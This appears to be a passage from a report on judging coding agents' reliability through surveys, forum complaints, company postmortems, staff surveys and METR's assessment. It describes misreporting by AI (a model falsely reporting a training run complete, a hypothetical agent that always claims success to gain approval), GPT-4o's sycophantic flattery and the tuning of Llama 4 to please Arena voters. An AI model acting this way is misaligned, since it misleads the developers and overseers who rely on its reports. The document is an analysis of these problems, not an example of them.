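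The preference for familiar code has a similar explanation. Developers can spot errors most easily in code they know. That fits the 48% of respondents who trust AI when they can easily verify its work. Their answer is weak evidence of how often agents are wrong, but it shows that their trust depends on being able to check the work. An agent that is right more often but harder to check could be less useful to them.

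Other answers aren't evidence about checking, though they look like it. Stack Overflow reports that 93% of users think verifying AI's answers comes down to citing sources. But the question was how important it is for AI to cite its sources, and the 93% includes the 14% who called it only somewhat important. A source can support a factual claim, but a developer checks a bug fix by reading the code and running it. Similarly, 75% of respondents told Stack Overflow in 2025 that they would ask a person when they didn't trust AI's answer, but that figure doesn't measure how often they distrust one.

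In the 2025 survey, which came closest to measuring the common complaint, 45% of respondents named solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. These answers show that the problem is widespread but not how much time each developer loses to it, since someone who loses ten minutes a month and someone who loses a day a week can give the same answers.

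A survey could measure reliability better by asking each respondent about the last task they gave an agent: what it was, whether they used the result, how many minutes they spent correcting it, and whether they would have accepted it without checking. Asking about the last task stops people from choosing a memorable success or disaster. With 14,000 answers, Stack Overflow could estimate how often agents' work is usable for each common kind of task, at least among its own respondents. The estimate would still miss faults that nobody had found, so the survey would have to ask the same people about the same task again some months later.

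## Who posts complaints and praise, and what their posts have revealed

Forum posts are even less representative than surveys because people mostly write them when they feel strongly. But several times, waves of complaints have led AI companies to find faults that their own tests had missed.

### Why strong opinions dominate

Most research on this kind of selection is about product reviews. Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009), in *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, found that Amazon ratings cluster at five stars, with a smaller peak at one star and few in between. When they had everyone in an experiment rate the same product, most ratings fell in the middle. People with lukewarm opinions seldom write reviews. People who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, which helps explain why five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews.

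*The Polarity of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) found similar extremes in more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Frequent reviewers gave more moderate ratings than infrequent ones. If developers behave the same way, someone who writes about every tool they try is a better guide to an agent's reliability than someone whose only post in a year is about a deleted database.

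Votes then decide which posts most readers see. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave new comments on a news site one random vote. An upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length increased clicks by 2.3%. Neither study was about coding agents. But when Agarwal and colleagues collected Reddit threads about code review, they chose not to filter by popularity, because that would have removed minority views.

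Claims can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. One Hacker News user estimated that Claude Code missed about 25% of instructions. A headline on the developer site DEV Community then read *Claude Code Quality Drops Post-4.6, Users Report 25% Task Failure Rate*. It changed one user to "users" and missed instructions to "task failure", although an agent can miss an instruction and still finish the task.

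Some websites publish only one side. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects complaints posted on Hacker News on 1 and 2 September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the users who condemned it had barely had time to try it. The article mentions that other users defended the new models, but a site that documents AI's downsides has no reason to collect reports of uneventful sessions.

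Disappointed developers are easy to miss in posts, as they are in surveys of daily users. Someone who gives up on an agent after a week may never mention it, while someone still using it a year later has had many chances to post.

Some praise is advertising. Companies that sell agents publish articles about them, and consultants and course sellers have their own reasons to praise them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had recruited paid reviewers through Facebook groups. Ratings rose while the sellers were recruiting and fell after they stopped. There seems to be no comparable study of coding agents, so it is unclear how much of the praise for them is paid. Warnings about agents can also be advertising when they come from a company whose product catches agents' mistakes.

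### A thousand users and 38 posts

Suppose 1,000 developers use an agent, and in one week 100 of them have serious trouble. If 20% of those 100 post about it, there are 20 complaints. If 2% of the other 900, who are content, post praise, there are 18 positive posts. Complaints are then 20 of the 38 posts, or 53%, although only 10% of the developers had serious trouble.

The following week an update goes wrong, and 200 developers have trouble. If people post at the same rates as before, there are 40 complaints. The forum still makes the agent look much worse than it is, but complaints have doubled along with the number of developers in trouble.

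Complaints can also double for other reasons.

| What changes | Complaints | Praise | Complaints as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| The number of developers in trouble doubles | 40 | 16 | 71% |
| The number of users doubles, with 10% still in trouble | 40 | 36 | 53% |
| Developers in trouble become twice as likely to post | 40 | 18 | 69% |

Growth in the number of users is easy to recognise because praise increases along with complaints. A faulty update and a popular thread that encourages more unhappy people to post affect the numbers of complaints and praise in almost the same way, so someone has to read the posts and look for new symptoms to tell them apart.

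Complaints can also fall when the agent hasn't improved. Suppose 100 developers have trouble with it in the first week and 20 of them post complaints. If 50 of the 100 then quietly stop using the agent, and the other 50 have trouble again and complain at the same rate, the forum gets 10 complaints in the second week.

Comparisons work best over short periods because posting habits change quickly. Among the Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected, the share that mentioned AI rose from under 1% before 2023 to roughly two-thirds in 2026. A rise in complaints about AI over those years would provide almost no evidence about its quality, but changing habits are less likely to explain a jump from one week to the next.

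### Claude in August and September 2025

In late summer 2025 many users said, correctly, that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests.

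About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages would probably go there too. One developer could therefore get poor results for an afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. Both could post honest accounts, and each might suspect the other of using the agent badly.

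The second fault, which began on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to pieces of text that should hardly ever appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The third fault came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, and sometimes removed the most likely next piece of text from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so a user who tried to reproduce the problem might see nothing wrong.

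In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's admission that its regular evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". This was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A developer watching would see those mistakes, but an evaluation that checks only the final result would count the run as a success. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept its engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

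Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day the routing fault spread, but Anthropic didn't connect the two at first. For the previous three weeks, the fault had affected so few requests that complaints about it didn't stand out from the usual ones. The timing of the jump was better evidence than the number of complaints. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate the faults.

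Users were less reliable about the cause. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) appeared on 9 September, when Anthropic had confirmed problems with two smaller models but not with its best one, Claude Opus 4.1. The blogger insisted that Opus 4.1 had been awful too. This was at least partly right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault that corrupted output affected Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August.

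But the blogger also suspected that Anthropic might have lowered quality on purpose to cope with demand, pointing to new usage limits that took effect on 28 August. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality for that reason. Outsiders can't check the denial, but the three faults explain the timing and the strange symptoms better than a deliberate cut would. The blogger's main example was a long document that Opus 4.1 lost track of after 2,000 words. Readers could tell from this that the answer was bad, but not whether it was caused by a bug, a deliberate cut or a limitation the model had always had.

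Some complaints from that summer probably had nothing to do with these faults. InfoQ quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the company was already having capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again the next spring. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. On 23 April Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again identified three causes.

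| Change to Claude Code | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted to save time when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

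The deletion was supposed to happen once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it happened again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic thinks the bug also led to a seemingly unrelated complaint, that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

These changes affected different people at different times. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the reported symptoms varied wildly depending on when people used the agent and which features they relied on. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although a sceptical reader could easily have taken their inconsistency as a sign that nothing was wrong.

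A benchmark could have missed the decline, because the models hadn't changed and neither had the API, the interface through which other software uses them. A researcher who tested a model through the API, using software other than Claude Code, would have found it as good as before. Developers who complained about Claude Code and researchers who found no change in the model could both have been right.

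Anthropic's own staff weren't in a good position to notice either. Many were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from them. The bug also got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. When the company later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the code that introduced the bug and the related codebases, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

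Weeks of testing had shown no sign that the instruction about short answers did harm. Anthropic then ran a wider range of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Benchmark scores can vary by that much from run to run, so a single run could easily have missed the drop.

Unlike the other changes, the lower reasoning effort was Anthropic's choice. In the company's tests, medium effort produced slightly worse results but much faster answers, and it avoided very long waits that made the program seem frozen. Anthropic announced the change inside Claude Code, and most users left the setting alone. Anthropic has said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models themselves, but users who suspected that it had given up some quality for speed were right about this default. Anthropic reversed the decision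 after users said they preferred the better answers.

### Codex complaints without a single cause

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased around the release of its GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. Neither the Codex team's main statistics nor its own use of the agent had shown a decline, but the team assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

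OpenAI did find several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, so the file could be lost if the user interrupted it. Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, as when an answer about a C# program changed from English to Korean.

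The language bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but reports of it were useful because nobody could blame an unexpected switch to Korean on taste or a badly written prompt.

Other complaints came partly from changes in how people used Codex. More sessions had become long enough for Codex to summarise the earlier conversation, and the team confirmed in evaluations that each summary made results worse. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools, and the team recommended simpler setups. These developers could have been getting worse results even if Codex itself hadn't declined.

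The team found no support for some suspicions. Users said tasks took much longer, but average response times had improved. The team did, however, find cases in which Codex kept retrying a task with longer and longer waits. Web search and recent changes to the instructions hadn't reduced quality either. Tibo's report is especially useful because it includes these negative results. A company has more reason to publish an investigation that finds a clear fault than one that finds nothing, so published reports probably make users' complaints look more accurate than they are. Anthropic's two reports can't show how many other waves of complaints had no technical cause.

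In a later case, OpenAI reported on its status page that some complaints about Codex limits running out too quickly were due to fraud checks that had wrongly restricted certain accounts. After the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, security checks sent some users to another model. According to a reply in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI had not yet begun notifying them in Codex but planned to. Those users would have had good reason to think the agent had suddenly got worse, and no easy way to find out why.

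### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In spring 2023 users began saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, denied in July that the company had made it dumber. He suggested that people who used it more were noticing faults they had missed before.

Days later, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of the model's programs that worked without edits had fallen from 52% to 10%.

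Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always said they weren't. The model had changed its usual guess rather than lost an ability, so a test made up only of non-primes would have shown a large improvement.

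The programming result mostly reflected formatting. The June model put its code inside marks that chat windows use to format code, and the researchers' automatic check rejected programs that included them. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the marks in a revision of their study, the June model did better than the March one.

In the revised study, which used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. This conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version was mostly guessing. The study provides some evidence that GPT-4 got worse at one narrow task, but its first results didn't show a general loss of ability.

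A change in behaviour can still cause trouble. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically could have found that most of it suddenly failed, even though the model could program as well as before. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that users whose usual prompts no longer work will take little comfort in knowing that the model still has the ability. Users could be right that their prompts had stopped working, but that was not enough evidence to conclude that the model had become less intelligent.

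Late in 2023 many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and hadn't intended any such change. In January 2024 it released a new version partly to reduce this laziness, so it evidently accepted that the behaviour was real, whether or not it was new.

### Bad and good AI bug reports at curl

One well-informed person can also express conflicting opinions. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. For years the project paid people who found security flaws in it. In *The I in LLM Stands for Intelligence* (2024), Stenberg described reports written with AI that looked professional but described flaws that didn't exist. In May 2025 he said that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI's help and that he would ban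 people who submitted worthless ones.

*Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports to curl were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports described a real security flaw. Each report took up three or four people for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour on each report and one in 20 is real, the project uses 60 hours of work to find one flaw. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

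But in September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI-assisted tools. Stenberg was impressed, and in *A New Breed of Analyzers* (2025) he wrote that the project had made about 50 fixes as a result. Most of the faults were minor, but they were real, and the tools curl had used for years had missed some of them.

Someone who hopes for a reward and can't judge whether a flaw is real may submit whatever a model writes and leave the maintainers to check it. Rogers had the expertise to choose good tools and assess what they found. But he also used tools built for finding bugs, while many of the bad reports seem to have come from general chatbots. So skill explains only part of the difference, and we can't tell from this case how much.

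By spring 2026 Stenberg said he was getting less slop, but so many good reports that he spent hours a day on them. The models had improved by then, and the end of the rewards had removed one reason to send in guesses. Both of his 2025 opinions were well founded, and quoting only one would have given a badly misleading picture of what AI could do for curl.

### What makes a post informative

A useful post gives the version of the agent's software as well as the model's name, because the faults of spring 2026 affected people who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code but not those who used it through the API. The date, the reasoning setting and the kind of subscription can also matter.

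In the August 2026 forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user wrote that ChatGPT displayed GPT-5.6 Sol while a data field listed the smaller GPT-5.5 mini as the model that had answered. The user had noticed this since the weekend of 22 August, and only in ordinary chats, never in Codex. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied that account activity could temporarily limit access to certain models. That fits what the user described but doesn't explain why the display was wrong. Another user claimed that OpenAI secretly switched models in Codex too, and suggested running the same benchmark through a subscription and through the API. That would be a good test, but the user didn't post any results.

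To judge a developer's claim that an agent can't handle a large codebase, readers also need to know what the developer asked for, how big the codebase was and whether it had tests. Praise needs the same detail, because an agent that builds a small web page in ten minutes may be no help with a database that a company has been extending for 15 years.

A report of a failure that someone else can reproduce is much stronger evidence than a general verdict such as "absolutely horrendous", which nobody can test. One complaint collected in The AI Downside is that an Opus model ran a set of tests, searched the output for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that had failed. Another developer can set up a failing test and see whether the model makes the same mistake.

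In another forum thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, someone replied asking users to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send in the session's ID. A new chat shows whether the fault comes from the agent or from a long conversation full of summaries. The ID lets engineers check what happened on the company's side. With reports like these, the Codex team could trace a conversation to the exact hardware it ran on. Agents don't give the same answer every time, so a developer should also report how many attempts failed, such as four out of five.

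Many similar reports at the same time are strong evidence only if people wrote them independently. If an agent normally gets 20 unrelated complaints a week, chance alone would produce 40 or more in fewer than one week in 10,000. But suppose every complaint attracts four replies from people who merely agree with it. The usual 20 posts then represent 4 separate experiences, and 40 posts represent 8. Chance alone would produce 8 or more in about one week in 20.

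The thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* contains replies as short as "Me too". Some posters say that Codex has become worse at small tasks, while others say that it hangs in their code editor, which could be a different fault. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if people who hadn't read one another's posts had described the same unusual symptom in the same week. Companies can check for a common cause better than readers can, by looking at whether the affected sessions share a server, a software version or a setting.

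## Whether developers' judgment should shape release, use and evaluation

Users' complaints helped Anthropic and OpenAI find faults in agents they had already released. Companies could also consult developers before a release, teams could use their own developers' experience to decide what an agent may do, and evaluators could include developers' opinions in their scores. Mistakes would do more harm in some of these cases than in others. A vague misgiving may be reason enough to delay a release, since a company loses little by holding back a good model for a week, but a public ranking based on vague misgivings would mislead people who relied on it.

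### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The case shows that a company can release a flawed model when its metrics look good but its testers are uneasy, although GPT-4o was a general chatbot rather than a coding agent.

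OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked an update before launch. OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and safety. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Experienced model designers on its staff also used the model and judged how it felt, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". The automated tests generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some of the designers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

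Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A manager who heard their comments couldn't have known whether they had found something harmful or just preferred the old style. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad.

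The testers' unease was therefore a good reason to investigate but a weak reason to cancel the launch. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and writing one might have taken days. The company has since added such tests and promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The promise does not specify how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch.

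### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has used its employees' judgment to decide whether its models can automate AI research. Under its safety policy, a model crosses a threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic used to show that models were below this threshold by showing that they failed a set of research tasks. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic says the model beat top human performance on all these tasks, so the tasks can no longer show that a model is below the threshold.

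For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic couldn't count that person as a no. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, who might then have felt pressure to change them. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so employees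 who thought the chance was 1% or 49% had to choose the same answer. Anthropic also introduced the question as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mostly based on evidence from outside the survey.

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened before, but this time it held no such discussions. That removed one source of pressure on respondents to lower their estimates, although the company still assumed that the worrying answers were too high.

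Eighteen people are too few to estimate what researchers at the company think. Even in a random sample, one yes in 18 would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of them agreeing. Counting opinions may also be the wrong approach. If one employee really has found a way to hand an entry-level job to the model, the other 17 may not have tried it, and Anthropic would learn more by watching that employee work than by surveying another hundred.

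Anthropic made its decision mainly because employees had used Mythos Preview extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The company calls this a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, and admits that its basis is hard to show to outsiders. It published three examples of failures to illustrate the judgment.

In one example, the model wrote a tutorial about computer chips. When the user asked for a "triple-check", the check turned up four more errors, including a function the model had invented. The model also reported that a training run was complete after mistaking the target for the progress so far. In another, it gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question about Anthropic's own software interface, and found the correct answer only when the user asked it to run a test. In the third, it ran about 160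 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

These examples closely match developers' complaints about plausible but wrong work, and they come from a company with strong reasons to want a better model. Anthropic says several full-time employees had been working on such problems for months. But it found the examples by searching internal reports of trouble and didn't say how many sessions had gone well.

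In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was also "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complained that models had become too capable for the autonomy tests and that Anthropic was "going on vibes", with no sign of a fix.

### Staff testimony in METR's November assessment

A small METR team examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

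Most of the public support for this estimate comes from benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also used employee surveys and roughly 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes one researcher as saying that some experiments hadn't seemed worth running when a single idea took a day or two of programming, and that people tried far more of them with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, the average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

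METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A 12-fold gain in personal speed could still be compatible with a twofold gain in the company's progress. Suppose that half the time needed to improve a model is staff work and the other half is waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't shorten. If staff work becomes 12 times faster, the total time falls from 1 to

0.5 + (0.5 / 12) ≈ 0.54,

so progress is only about 1.85 times as fast. The interviews were more useful than the polls because they suggested causes that METR could look for in the company's records. They didn't settle how much of the acceleration came from AI, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about it.

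That share matters because Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would put the figure between about 1.2 and 2.6. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

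### Whether employees are good witnesses

Employees often have evidence that nobody else has. METR did not request or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models for its November assessment, so only the company's staff could describe what working with them was like. For an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

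Employees have conflicts of interest that can push them to understate or overstate a model's abilities. If Anthropic's staff say that a model can't replace them, the company avoids the stricter precautions that would follow from crossing its threshold, and if they say that it makes them four times as productive, they help to advertise it. They may also feel observed, since the first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name.

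Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, and one METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic could redact the final report and could review and edit the Mythos 5.1 summary before METR approved the text.

Staff may not even agree on what a question about productivity means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the reported fourfold gain measures. On one straightforward reading, AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it. An employee who meant only that writing code takes a quarter of the time would be making a much smaller claim.

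Employees are most believable when they describe a particular failure or a job they no longer do by hand, because someone else can check these accounts against the company's records. Their estimates of the agents' total effect deserve much less weight.

### Rules for using agents

A team deciding how to use an agent needs to know how well the agent works on the team's code. The team's own developers see this, so the team doesn't need a representative sample of the world's developers. Selection effects, which make forum posts and surveys hard to interpret, are a smaller problem if everyone on the team reports their results. Reviewers have to report too, because they may be losing the time that the agent's users save.

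Open-source projects have set some of the clearest rules, but the rules vary widely. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, made it "expressly forbidden" to contribute anything created with the help of AI language tools. The emulator project QEMU announced in 2025 that it would decline contributions believed to contain AI-generated code. Fedora, another version of Linux, adopted a policy in 2025 that allows AI assistance, but contributors must take responsibility for what they submit and disclose when a significant part of it comes unchanged from a tool. Linux kernel developers let people credit an AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line, but only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

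A project may ban AI-generated code for reasons other than reliability. Gentoo's council cited copyright and ethics as well as quality, and QEMU's main concern was the legal status of the code. A better model would address only the complaint about quality. Rules that make contributors responsible for the code they submit are easier to defend on the evidence about reliability, because they work whether the agent is good or bad. They return the first round of checking to the person who ran the agent, as overloaded reviewers have been asking.

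There is little good evidence on whether the rules work. After a ban, a project may receive fewer contributions labelled as AI-written because people have stopped using agents or because they have stopped admitting it. Xia and Miller had the same trouble telling human code from unlabelled AI code. Curl received fewer worthless security reports after it stopped paying rewards, but models were also improving. A project could separate these effects by introducing a disclosure rule in a random half of its repositories and comparing how long reviewers spend on each contribution and how many faults they find later between the two halves.

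Companies' rules are usually internal, but their developers' habits suggest what sensible ones would contain. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. According to OwnYourAI, which reproduces the study, employees often gave Claude tasks that were low-stakes, boring or easy to verify. A company can turn this habit into a rule by considering three quantities. If f is how often the agent fails, m is the share of failures that review misses, and D is the damage from a missed failure, the expected damage per task is

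f × m × D.

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks and reviewers miss a fifth of the failures. If a missed failure wastes 2 hours, the expected loss is about 2 minutes per task. If it wastes 100 hours, the expected loss is 2 hours per task, which is longer than many tasks would take by hand.

Developers may misjudge how often agents fail (f), which changes with every new model. They usually know much more about how likely a failure is to be missed (m) and how much damage it would do (D), because they know which parts of the system have good tests and which could lose customers' data. A company can therefore restrict agents where damage would be high and checking is hard, even if its developers disagree about how often agents fail. This rule also fits the views of Stack Overflow respondents who trust AI when its output is easy to verify.

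This approach can become too cautious if nobody revises it. If developers never give an agent difficult work, they will never learn that a newer one can do it. A team can avoid this by giving the current agent a few harder tasks each month and having the results reviewed by someone who doesn't know who did the work.

### Training for approval

Asking developers which agent they prefer is one way to measure reliability, and their answers can reflect faults that no test covers. But once a company tries to raise its approval score, it may find ways to please people without improving the agent's work.

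OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example. During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with a mixture of reward signals and makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

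Chatbot Arena had a similar problem. Visitors to this website enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had a rating of 1417, which put it second. The version that Meta released to the public was different, and when the site added it to the ranking, it came 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji.

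Later that month, researchers led by Shivalika Singh at the AI company Cohere argued in a paper called The Leaderboard Illusion that the site favoured large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions before releasing Llama 4, and said that companies were allowed to withhold all but their best result. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that testing before release helps companies find the model people like best.

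Choosing the best of many results inflates a rating even if nobody designs a model to win votes. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. That raises the predicted win rate against an equal rival only from 50% to 53%, so chance can't explain a fall from second place to 32nd. Meta's case is mainly a warning about models built to please voters.

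A developer may approve a coding agent's work before finding out whether it is sound. Suppose one agent completes 80% of its tasks and reports its failures, so it gets a thumbs-up for 80% of them. Another completes 75% but always reports success, and developers notice half of its failures before they rate it. It gets a thumbs-up for the 75% it completed and the 12.5% that failed unnoticed, or 87.5% in total. A company that trained for approval would choose the worse agent. It could avoid some of this error by asking for ratings again a month later, when developers had noticed more of the failures.

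### Better ways to collect developers' judgment

METR's blind review of code that had passed tests also included ways to judge the reviewers. Reviewers had to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and record how long each review took, and they got a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Without such a bonus, a reviewer paid by the hour has little reason to be careful about code that will never enter a real project.

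Testers' vague misgivings are easier to evaluate when stated as predictions. Before seeing the A/B results, each tester could write down the chance that the company would withdraw the update within a month. The forecast can be scored as (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the company withdraws the update within that time and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so a tester who said 30% would have scored 0.49, and one who said 5% would have scored about 0.90. If OpenAI had kept the update, their scores would have been 0.09 and 0.0025.

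A single launch provides little evidence about a tester's judgment, and OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. So testers would have to make many narrower predictions, such as whether users would report more functions made up by the model than before. After a few launches, the company would have some idea which testers' unease to take seriously.

Companies know how many sessions took place, so they can also calculate the rate of reported failures. Suppose developers report 50 serious failures in 100,000 sessions, and auditors find 15 in a random sample of 500 sessions, or 3%. That implies about 3,000 serious failures in total, of which developers reported about one in 60. If reports double the next month, a second audit can show whether failures doubled or developers just became more willing to report them.

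A language model could do some of the auditing, but people would have to check its results. METR used one to estimate how long coding tasks would take by hand and found that its estimates usually agreed with 34 human estimates only to within a factor of two or three.

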